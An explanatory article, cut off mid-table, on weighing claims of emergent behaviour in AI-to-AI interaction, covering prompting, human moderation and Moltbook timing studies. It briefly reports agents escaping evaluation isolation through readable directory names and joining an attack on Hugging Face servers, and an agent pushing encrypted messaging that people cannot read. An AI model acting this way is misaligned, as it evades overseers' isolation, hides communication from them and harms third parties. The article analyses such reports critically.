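# Judging claims of new emergent behaviour in small studies of AI-to-AI interaction

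## What a "first documented" claim asserts

In AI-to-AI interaction, the output of one language model becomes input to another model or to another copy of the same model. Engineers use it to divide a job among several models, social scientists use it to simulate groups of people, and hobbyists try it out of curiosity. Sometimes the models do something nobody planned, and the people watching announce a first. *First documented case of AI to AI consciousness transmission*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one such announcement. Universities make them too. Quadir described a study of conventions among groups of models as "first-of-its-kind" in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a press release from City St George's, University of London.

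A "first documented" claim is a statement that a behaviour has never been reported before. Anyone who accepts one usually accepts half a dozen other statements with it, which need quite different evidence.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities goes by the name of sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picks are. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

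*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. Each pick becomes part of the text that all later picks depend on, so at ordinary settings two conversations that open with identical words can diverge after a few tokens and end up very different.

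The text that a model receives is its context. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, which takes in a prompt, returns an answer and retains nothing. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation only because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages at every turn. The context normally begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. Transcripts often leave out the system prompt, so a reader may see every word the models exchanged and still miss the instruction that led to their behaviour.

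When two models talk, each one's messages become part of the other's context. If one model happens to write "cfg" for "configuration", the other may start using it too, because models strongly tend to continue in the style of the text in their context. A shorthand can develop this way without any plan to create one.

An agent is a model that can also act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser or a file editor, stores notes and calls the model again with the results. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, sort these systems into six levels and use e-mail to illustrate the differences. At the lowest level, a model summarises a single message on request. Some levels up, a model with memory and tools monitors the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and sends follow-ups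 unprompted. Higher still, several such agents handle the mail of different departments and negotiate over who does what.

A run is one complete execution of an experiment from a fresh start, however many agents or messages it includes. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model work on mathematical puzzles in private workspaces, with up to 160 steps for each copy. When all five had stopped, the software scored their answers. All of this counts as one run, even though it could include up to 800 steps and, with some models, around thirty messages.

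### Relayed conversations, closed simulations and open platforms

In the simplest kind of study, a person copies messages between two chatbots open in separate browser windows. The LessWrong post is based on an exchange like this between two instances of Anthropic's model Claude, one fresh and the other more than six hours into a conversation with the post's author. The author reported that the fresh instance soon showed emotional investment in the author's affairs. The author was acting as a moderator, meaning anyone who relays, selects, edits, steers or stops the exchange between models.

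In a closed simulation, investigators build the whole setting: the agents, their instructions, their tools and their environment. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a long-running simulation of a town where agents move about, work, vote and make laws. It compares this simulation with two predecessors, Smallville and Project Sid. Project Sid put large populations of agents into the video game Minecraft. Investigators can keep complete logs of a closed simulation and restart it from the same conditions, though repeating a run that lasts weeks is expensive.

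Researchers don't control open platforms such as Moltbook, an online community of AI agents set up by many different people with many different instructions. They can read what the agents post, but they can't reset the site and run it again. Comparing these platforms with human communities is also difficult. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists several features of AI platforms that could be mistaken for differences between machines and people. The platforms are mostly in English, they lean towards technology and cryptocurrency, and they are young, so their members have had little time to settle on conventions.

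### Seven claims in four words

In an invented but plausible study, a researcher passes messages between two chatbots in five conversations, and in three of them the models settle on a private shorthand. No shorthand appears in five control sessions, in which a model writes alone. The report is titled "First documented emergent protocol".

In a claim such as "first documented emergent protocol", "documented" implies that the models did what is described, and "first" means that nobody had documented it before. "Emergent" has several senses. The one that matters most for AI-to-AI interaction is that the behaviour arises from the interaction of several agents and is absent when each works alone. Readers also tend to take the word to mean that nobody asked for the behaviour and that the models did not copy it from their training data. "Protocol" describes the behaviour, and the description may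 be wrong. None of the four words means that the behaviour recurs, so readers who conclude that chatbots form protocols, rather than that two chatbots did so on three occasions, have added that claim themselves.

Each of the seven can fail while the other six hold.

1. The models did it. Perhaps the researcher got tired of pasting long messages and trimmed them on the way, and the abbreviations that stuck were the researcher's. The models then passed the trimmed forms back and forth until they became routine. Nobody requested a shorthand and the exchange was necessary for it, but a person invented it.

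2. Nobody asked for it. The system prompt might have told both chatbots to agree on abbreviations where useful. Something close to this happens in practice. The hobbyist snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, set out to reproduce "emergent collaborative behavior" among agents in a shared directory, and the agents duly found one another. Their instructions had told them to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" there.

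3. It arose from their interaction. The control sessions seem to settle this, unless the lone model was writing an essay while the pairs were describing the same twenty objects over and over. A model with the same repetitive job and no partner might have started abbreviating too.

4. It was not copied from training data. Language models have met telegraph codes, text-message spelling and accounts of experiments in which strangers invent signals. A partner may be exactly what triggers the remembered pattern, so a behaviour can depend on interaction and still be a copy. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that in open-ended simulations it is hard to separate what comes out of the exchange from what the models retrieve from pretraining.

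5. The description is correct. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for sending and reading messages. If both chatbots merely dropped their vowels, and any patient reader could follow them, then something real happened under the wrong name.

6. It recurs. Three conversations out of five is what one batch produced. The next fifty might produce none, say because the company has updated the chatbot in the meantime. The three would still have happened.

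7. Nobody saw it before. Another person may have published the same result a year earlier, which would cost the report its "first" and nothing else.

The claims are not fully independent. If the transcripts were forged and no shorthand had ever appeared, most of the other claims would have no subject. Otherwise, a verdict on one claim doesn't settle the others. Finding a precedent doesn't show that the shorthand was an illusion, nor does repeating the study fifty times show that it was unprompted, since each repetition includes the same system prompt.

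News coverage of Emergence World shows how claims of different quality end up in one sentence. Euronews reported on the start-up Emergence's second series of worlds, which followed eight small populations of agents, under the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Baronchelli (2026), who has studied shared conventions for twenty years, assessed the claims separately. The evidence supported the finding that agents in one world came to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and that other agents picked the phrase up, though nobody had instructed them to coin expressions or rewarded them for it. But the agents had not been shown to invent an entirely new language or to hide their conversations on purpose. Some messages were compressed, and others used shared metaphors or jargon with no clear referent. Baronchelli also pointed to earlier work,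 including *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), in which very simple simulated agents converged on common words. Whether agents without a language model count as a precedent depends on the exact claim of novelty in the later report.

### Existence and rate

An existence claim is that something happened at least once, while a rate claim is about how often it happens under given conditions. One well-recorded run can establish that a behaviour occurred, however many later runs fail to reproduce it.

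A behaviour can matter a great deal even if it has happened only once. Eichhorn and colleagues recount that agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during evaluations in July 2026 found that they could create directory names which other agents could read, and used this to make a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This incident does not show how often isolated agents will find each other in the next evaluation.

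Evidence that a behaviour can occur is most easily mistaken for evidence of how often it occurs when a single run produces a lot of detail. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier series of Emergence World, in which five worlds ran for 15 days from the same start. The world of agents running on xAI's Grok lost all 10 of them within four days, while the world running on Google's Gemini kept all 10. This doesn't show that Grok societies generally collapse or that Gemini societies generally survive, because there was only one world of each and a second might have gone differently. Baronchelli made the same point about the second series, in which Emergence again ran each world once, saying that it establishes that shared expressions can arise but not how reliably they do. Euronews reported that up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to humans, but that is a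 share of the messages inside worlds that each ran once. Nobody has measured how many worlds out of a hundred would go the same way.

For the invented study, "in three of our five conversations the models settled on a shorthand" is an existence claim with three examples. "Chatbots settle on a shorthand about 60% of the time" is a rate claim, which five conversations support poorly.

### Capability and propensity

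Whether a behaviour was requested is a separate question from how often it occurs. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For AI-to-AI interaction, it is useful to distinguish what a model can do when asked from what it tends to do unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing capability with propensity among the common faults of existing propensity tests.

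Eichhorn and colleagues designed their experiment around the gap between what models can do and what they tend to do. Earlier studies had mostly told agents to communicate and then measured how well they did it. Eichhorn and colleagues stated in the system prompt that a message board was available, but didn't tell agents to use it or mention other agents. When all five copies had the same eight puzzles and eight queries for each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna posted none, and neither did three of Anthropic's models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. These counts show a difference in propensity, and nobody would infer from them that Opus is unable to post a message.

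Even a propensity depends on conditions. In a variant without the board, the investigators gave five of the models a shared folder that the prompt never mentioned. When the folder contained a note from a fictitious agent asking for data, several models wrote back, and Astra did so in every run with four or eight queries per puzzle. Luna wrote nothing in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The claim "Frontier agents voluntarily communicate" was therefore true in this experiment only when they had a board or a note.

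The title of Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents a capability as a propensity. The funder's post introduces GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on communication between agents. In one scenario, an alien visitor has fallen ill, and a stranger at its side must describe the symptoms to a distant doctor. The patient gets worse if the two take too long to communicate. The designers expected that the pair might develop time-saving conventions, especially over repeated rounds, and a picture caption describes agents developing a language "under pressure". A shorthand that appears in such a scenario is good evidence that agents can build one when the task rewards brevity. The title leaves out the pressure, so it reads as though agents do this wherever they meet. The overstatement comes from the title rather than the experiment, since the researchers list when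 and how such languages arise among their open questions.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse because "it can happen" sounds like both an existence claim and a capability claim. If the researcher in the invented study had told both chatbots to agree on a shorthand, and all five pairs had done so, the result would have been a high success rate for a capability, but no evidence about propensity. As it is, the three conversations are a few instances of what may be a propensity, provided that nothing in the researcher's messages or the system prompts asked for a shorthand.

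## Moderation: whether people produced the behaviour

Even if a model generated every word of a transcript, a person may have decided which words got into it. In the invented study of chatbot shorthand, the researcher might have come up with the abbreviations. This is fairly easy to check with one researcher and two browser windows, but much harder on an open platform, where thousands of owners can nudge their agents in private.

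### Ways into an "AI-only" exchange

People can influence an exchange between models in at least seven ways, and a different record would expose each.

| What the person does | How it can mislead | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Relays messages between two chats | Trims, paraphrases or adds remarks on the way | Complete exports of both chats, compared message by message |
| Chooses which replies to pass on | Steers the conversation while every word stays authentic | Every reply the model generated, including the discarded ones |
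| Edits the transcript | Removes the request that led to the behaviour, or tidies the wording | The original export, or a share link on the chatbot company's own site |
| Tells an agent to post | Makes a person's idea look like the agent's | The agent's session log, showing what set off each burst of activity |
| Stops at a striking moment | Makes a passing phase look like the destination | A stopping rule written down beforehand |
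| Publishes only the best transcript | Makes an exception look typical | A list of every run the person started |
| Removes content as a platform moderator | Changes what outside researchers can find | The platform's deletion log, or outsiders' snapshots from before and after |

Choosing between replies is the hardest of these to spot, because the moderator doesn't have to edit any text. Suppose a chatbot gives a mystical answer one time in ten, and the moderator generates five answers before choosing one. The chance that at least one is mystical is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. If the moderator passes that one on, both models will tend to continue in its style. A moderator who keeps picking the reply that seems most interesting can make a rare tangent the theme of the whole conversation.

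Deciding when to stop a conversation has a similar effect. Two models that are writing poems about unity at message 40 might be back to small talk by message 60, but readers can't know this if the transcript ends at 40. Leaving out whole transcripts mainly distorts claims about how often something happens, which is a question of sample size.

Without a record of the discarded replies, the claim that the models produced the behaviour depends on the moderator's memory, and a moderator who picked the interesting replies may sincerely remember only copying and pasting. A missing record isn't evidence of interference, since most hobbyists have no reason to keep the replies they discard.

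### Moltbook in January and February 2026

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and people may only read them. It opened to agents on 28 January 2026. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a loop of editable text files: one holds the agent's character, another holds its memory, and a third, the "heartbeat" file, wakes it on a schedule. An owner can also message the agent at any time and tell it what to post. On the site, these posts look the same as those the agent makes without such a message.

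*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion of claws and moulting called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and appeared to be inventing a private language. Screenshots spread quickly on social media, and Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity".

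Then researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which listed about 17,000 human accounts for the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" which ones people had written. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots. Some led to people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that had never been on the site.

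These discoveries undermine different claims. If a screenshot shows a post that never existed, the reported behaviour didn't happen. A marketing account gives a person a motive to produce the post, though the agent may still have written it. The ratio of 88 agents to one owner shows that the population figure was inflated, but not who wrote a particular post. Most of those agents never posted; Li found 55,932 authors in two weeks. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of the site's accounts and interactions, links 2,328 agents to the X handle of the site's creator, who made many of them for maintenance and testing. It links only four to the next largest handle. Either the other big owners' agents rarely posted, or those owners used many handles.

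A few cases are clearer because people confessed or the numbers were impossible. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook* (Astral Codex Ten), an account of the first weekend, describes a "Grok" that posted tenderly about Elon Musk. The real Grok's account on X had verified it, but a person later admitted to setting it up with a trick. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than there were agents, while a cryptocurrency in its name went on sale. Another agent, eudaemon_0, campaigned for encrypted messaging that people couldn't read, and the app it recommended was its owner's product.

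It is less clear whether a person produced Crustafarianism. The founding agent's owner said it happened "while I slept". Alexander suspected that a person had helped, because the site's agents were much better at starting projects than at continuing them, and this one had continued. The agent's session log could settle this by showing whether its owner sent a message before the founding post.

### Reading human involvement from timestamps

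Without such logs, Li tried to infer human involvement from when agents posted. The idea is that an agent woken by a scheduler should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li understood the Moltbook schedule to be one check every four hours or more.

The calculation begins with the timestamps of an agent's posts. Li left out comments, since agents may write those in reaction to others, and also left out agents with fewer than five posts. The next step is to compute the gaps between consecutive posts, dropping any under a second as duplicates. Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean gives the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

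CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

The CoV measures how irregularly an agent posts, regardless of how often it posts. Li called agents with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced, and treated values in between as unclear.

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours. The gaps between the first agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 0.71 and a CoV of 0.18. The second agent's gaps are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.78 and a CoV of 1.44. Under Li's thresholds, the first agent is autonomous and the second is human-influenced. The second agent's owner may have played with it for an evening and come back the next day, or the agent may have run on a laptop that the owner closed overnight.

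Li had 226,938 posts from fourteen days, and 9,838 authors had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six viral phenomena. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, and according to the abstract, four of the six phenomena traced to accounts with irregular timing. Li concluded that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

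### Problems with the method

Scheduled agents don't always post on schedule, because a heartbeat only prompts an agent to check the site and decide whether to post. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*) in the long run. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of about 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no person intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. If it posts more when the site is busy, its timing is even less regular.

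The four-hour rhythm is itself doubtful. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found no dominant four-hour cycle in the first week's activity, and the agents' synchrony was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual agents could still have kept four-hour schedules, since waking at different times would hide the cycle in the combined activity. But Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe a heartbeat of 30 minutes and found that the site changed its instructions to agents six times in 40 days, so an agent that followed them could have changed its rhythm partway through. The agents that Li classed as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while one post every four hours would make six. Some of them may have been running on different schedules, or on simple scripts.

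A bigger problem is that Li's description of the calculation includes no step to remove the shutdown after the breach, when the site was offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. An agent that posts every four hours whenever the site is up might have nine four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours. The mean gap is then 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12, and the CoV is 1.5, so under Li's thresholds the agent would be classified as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Even if it posted every four hours for the rest of the fourteen days, its CoV would stay just above 1. When Li analysed shorter periods after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% overall. Li attributes this to longer periods revealing more irregularity, but the shutdown could account for a good part of the difference.

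Li used the same shutdown as the main validation of the method. The site had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to show that agents under human direction returned first.

But every agent needed a person to log it back in. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention that day, and an attentive owner may well reconnect an agent and then leave it alone for a week. The missing step also matters here, because only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown have the long gap in their records. If early returners were mostly established agents, they would look irregular even if they were all fully automatic.

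The paper also contradicts itself about the shutdown. Li says that human-directed agents came back first, but explains the high autonomous share of 3–6 February by saying that heartbeat agents, which needed no reconfiguration, resumed before people re-engaged. The methods section gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, not 44. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down, and Lewis quotes posts from that day. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

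The paper has two versions, dated 7 and 12 February. In the first, Li classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, using a minimum of three posts. The 87.7% and 36.9% in the validation come from this version. Li repeated them in the second version, where the human-influenced share had risen to 54.8%, so the comparison no longer matches the classification it is supposed to validate.

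The first version also had supporting evidence that the second lost. In the first, agents with irregular timing more often belonged to X accounts without followers (28.5% of the most irregular, 18.3% of the most regular), and their posts scored higher on signs of human influence such as promotional language. Li argued that these relationships wouldn't appear if timing were only noise. In the second version's larger dataset, timing had no significant association with content or ownership (the strength was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1). The second version presents this as a sign that the measures capture different dimensions of human involvement. That could be true, particularly as the content measure had become a crude search for telltale phrases. But by Li's reasoning in the first version, this is also the result we would expect if timing were only noise.

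The count of viral cases also changed. According to the abstract of the first version, which Li submitted on 7 February, three of the six phenomena started with irregular accounts, one with an account of mixed timing, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. The second version gives the number that started with irregular accounts as four, although its detailed results still show three.

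| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold |

The fourth case is the anti-human manifestos. The second version counts a phenomenon as probably human-made if its first account was irregular or if its prevalence more than halved after the restart. The manifestos meet only the second condition. A fall in prevalence is weak evidence, because a topic can also lose share when its novelty wears off or when other posts multiply, as promotional posts did. Talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold, yet Li attributed that talk to the site's own suggestions to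 agents.

Li also judged by style, treating Crustafarianism's absurd humour and a scholarly post about error correction as signs of human composition, but language models can easily write both. Some people certainly staged things on Moltbook, but the good evidence for this comes from Stewart's tracing and the confession about Grok. The timing data don't show whether people wrote most of what went viral or agents came up with it on their own.

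### Automated accounts and their owners

Later studies found many accounts that were irregular but clearly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their 40 days of data. They counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold for irregularity at a CoV of 0.7, lower than Li's. Ninety-nine of the agents were irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is far too fast for a human. Such agents work in bursts and then go quiet, which produces a high CoV. The 100 are hardly typical, but they show that irregular timing doesn't imply that a person is typing.

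Lewis makes the same objection to Li directly. On this view, posting at regular intervals, day and night, for a week or more is good evidence of automation. Irregular posting proves little, because an automated agent may also post irregularly if another account mentions it and wakes it early, the site limits its requests, or its owner runs out of paid usage.

Lewis also looked for timing that would rule out typing by hand. The agent eudaemon_0 once published two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart. Another agent, Dominus, published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, on the site's first night. Dominus probably also wrote the post that Li identifies as the first about consciousness. Li dates that post to the same evening and describes it as a discussion of error correction across several fields, and Dominus had a post titled "Error Correction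 is Everywhere". Li classed the post's author as irregular. Dominus's rapid comments don't prove that software also produced the post, but they make irregular timing a poor reason to credit it to a person.

The secret-language claims include a similar case. An agent called void_watcher published "Moltspeak", an invented language with four words for "I", which refer to the current session, one of several parallel copies, the underlying model and a self rebuilt from notes. According to the post, void_watcher had convened six agents to design it. Three other agents commented, and about three minutes later void_watcher posted a specific reply to each comment, all within 1.1 seconds. The owner can't have prepared those replies in advance or typed them that fast.

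The owner could still have told the agent to invent a language and to answer anyone who commented. Fast replies show that software produced the text, but they don't show whether a person asked for it. Lewis grants that timing shows nothing about who wrote void_watcher's long essays, and the Moltspeak announcement is a similar long post.

The timing of activity on the site suggests that people were involved at some point. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe and inferred that people were running most agents interactively. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, also took this as a sign that operators often triggered the posts. The same pattern could also come from agents running unattended on computers that people switch off at night. Among posts that drew comments in Zhang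 and colleagues' data, the median time to the first comment was 16 seconds, which suggests that software was reading and replying, even if owners' working days determined when it ran.

Some researchers assume that people didn't produce the behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful and acknowledges that nobody checked whether all the accounts were non-human. A proper check would need records from the agents' owners. If a few hundred volunteers shared their agents' session logs, researchers could label each post by what triggered it (a schedule, another agent or the owner) and then test how well timing predicts the trigger. Li suggests a similar approach, a controlled experiment in which the researchers know which agents people are prompting.

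### A spontaneous society with little conversation

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest claim of spontaneity in *Agents in the Wild*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They write in the abstract that agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion" within three to five days. Their evidence is mostly keyword counts, such as nearly 100,000 mentions of governance-related terms and about as many of terms related to the economy. Whether these mentions amount to governance is a separate question about how to describe the behaviour. The study used an archive of public posts that doesn't include the messages owners sent to their agents, so the researchers couldn't check those messages for instructions to behave this way.

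The same study has plenty of evidence that the agents had not formed a society. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. More than half of all comments were exact duplicates. The community for Crustafarianism, the best-known religion, had 51 subscribers. A single bot had automatically reserved 30.1% of the communities, and few of these received a post.

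Other researchers confirm the general picture, but not every number. Zerhoudi and colleagues found reciprocity of 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Zhang and colleagues found no conversation more than four levels deep, but Brach and colleagues found one of 31 levels in data from roughly the same period. The limit of four therefore came from the archive, not the site. The great majority of conversations in both datasets were shallow.

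People running groups of accounts also distorted what looked popular. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents. In one operation, 136 accounts posted the same piece of cryptocurrency code 2,411 times. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were calls for "awakening" and similar appeals, and three of them came from accounts called EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. Li had identified these three and a fourth, WinWard, as a bot farm. The four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's early data, nearly all on 5 February, and when they commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li first attributed them to a single operator, but later allowed for several because their comments were more varied than expected. Either way, they weren't ordinary members of an agent society, so the scores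 of their posts are weak evidence of what other agents cared about.

### The platform as moderator

Moltbook's operators could change the behaviour of the whole agent population within hours because, as Zerhoudi and colleagues explain, agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and carried it out. After the operators redesigned the checklist in early March, daily posts halved. Anyone who saw only the posts might have concluded that the agents were losing interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing 41 archived copies of the instruction files with the changes in activity.

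Removals are harder to reconstruct. The site's data include markers for spam, deletion and failed verification, and about 10% of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had a spam flag. A study that filters out flagged posts describes a tidier community than the one the agents were reading. A post's absence from a dataset also doesn't prove that a moderator deleted it, because the collector may have missed it. When Lewis checked a public archive against the live site in July 2026, the archive lacked two posts and eight comments by void_watcher that were on the site.

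An agent can also go silent because moderators intervened. The site briefly suspended eudaemon_0, one of Lewis's clearest examples of automation, because it had failed a test meant to prove that it was an AI. The cause of the bot farm's disappearance is less clear. Its share of comments dropped from 32.1% to 0.5% after 5 February. Li credits the platform's intervention in one place but elsewhere says the scripts shut down by themselves. Moltbook's moderation log would show which explanation is correct.

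## Prompting: whether the behaviour was asked for

Somebody writes the instructions that start a conversation between models, even when no person takes part in it. A behaviour is spontaneous if the instructions, tools and people involved did not request it, describe it or make it the obvious choice. Many prompts do some of these things but not others, so it helps to treat spontaneity as a matter of degree.

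### From commands to open prompts

In the hypothetical study of chatbot shorthand, two models repeatedly describe the same twenty objects to each other. The researcher could have started them with any of these prompts.

| Degree | Sample line in the prompt | What a shorthand would then show |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | "Agree on abbreviations and use them in every message." | The models can build a shorthand on request |
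| Described | "Pairs who do this task often develop a private shorthand." | The models take up a suggestion |
| Rewarded | "Your team loses a point for every word you send." | The models find a shorthand when words are costly |
| Made easy by a role or tool | "You are a telegraph operator", or "You can use the tool *save_abbreviation*." | The models play the part, or use what is in front of them |
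| Left open | "Describe each object so that your partner can pick it out." | The models tend to do this when they have this task |

The rows are ordered from the most explicit prompt to the least, which isn't quite the same as ordering them by strength of influence. A stiff penalty for every word may produce a shorthand more reliably than a remark about what other pairs do. Even the last prompt has some influence, because describing the same objects repeatedly gives the models a reason to abbreviate.

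Studies fall all along this scale. The instructions snats gave agents in a shared directory were close to a command, and the GlossoGen scenario rewards brevity. Emergence World gives its agents a menu of named tools. Eichhorn and colleagues also gave their agents a named tool, a message board, but they never mentioned an empty folder, so its use was more open. A behaviour from the middle of the scale can still be a real finding, as long as the report mentions the reward, role or tool.

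In AI-to-AI interaction, an instruction can also reach a model through its partner. Suppose only one of the two chatbots has a line about abbreviations in its system prompt. It starts abbreviating, its messages enter the other's context, and the other follows suit. Anyone who reads only the second chatbot's system prompt will find no request. To back up the claim that nobody asked for the behaviour, a researcher has to publish the system prompts of all the agents, along with the tool descriptions and the opening message.

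### Deleting, reversing and paraphrasing a line

Reading a prompt can show whether it requested a behaviour, but not whether the request made a difference. Suppose both chatbots' prompts included the line "Keep messages short where you can". There are three ways to test its influence, each of which means rerunning the experiment with one change.

The first test is to delete the line that may have prompted the shorthand. If the shorthand disappears, it depended on that line, at least in combination with the rest of the prompt. If it persists, the line wasn't necessary, though some other line may have been. Sometimes either of two lines is enough to produce the shorthand. If the prompt also has a word limit, for example, deleting only one of the two may change nothing, so the researcher has to try deleting both.

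If the researcher reverses the line ("Write in full sentences and do not abbreviate") and a shorthand still appears, it is very unlikely to be obedience. But if no shorthand appears, the researcher learns only that the models follow bans, which they might do whether or not the original behaviour was spontaneous. Reversal is more useful as a second reference point, because the researcher can then compare the results without the line to the results of prompting for and against shorthand.

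A paraphrase ("Try to be brief") changes the words but keeps the meaning. Models react to wording and layout in ways that have little to do with meaning, so almost any edit can shift the results. Paraphrases give an idea of how large a shift to expect from edits that shouldn't matter. If deleting the line has no bigger effect than rewording it, little can be concluded from the deletion.

These accidental shifts can be very large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. They gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player out to maximise its payoff, but wrote it as a paragraph in some runs and as a bullet list in others. With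 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the persona was a bullet list. The gap between the two formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

If someone deleted a sentence from that persona and GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 20 points, the fall would be weak evidence that the sentence's meaning had mattered. The same fall in DeepSeek V3.2 would be stronger evidence. Not every change of presentation affected GPT-5.2, though. It behaved much as before when Ye and colleagues varied how the prompt set out the history of the game.

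Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, found wording to be less of a problem. In their simulated epidemic, ChatGPT decided each day whether each of 100 townspeople would stay at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no significant difference, though five runs of each version could be too few to detect a small one. Replacing "knows" with "learns" made the townspeople more cautious. Adding a line saying that they had enough savings also changed how much they went out. Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected "learns" to matter because it implies that the news is recent, but a careless tester could have counted it as a paraphrase.

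Testing every line of a prompt with several models soon gets expensive. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the claim. A report that only points to something worth studying needs a check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. An explanation of why it happens needs much more checking, and advice to policymakers needs more still. When the claim is that nobody asked for a behaviour, the obvious lines to test first are those that name the behaviour or resemble it.

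### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out how often researchers prompt for the behaviour they report. It sets out six requirements for simulations of human social behaviour, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers, found by searching four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026.

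| Principle | Requirement | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
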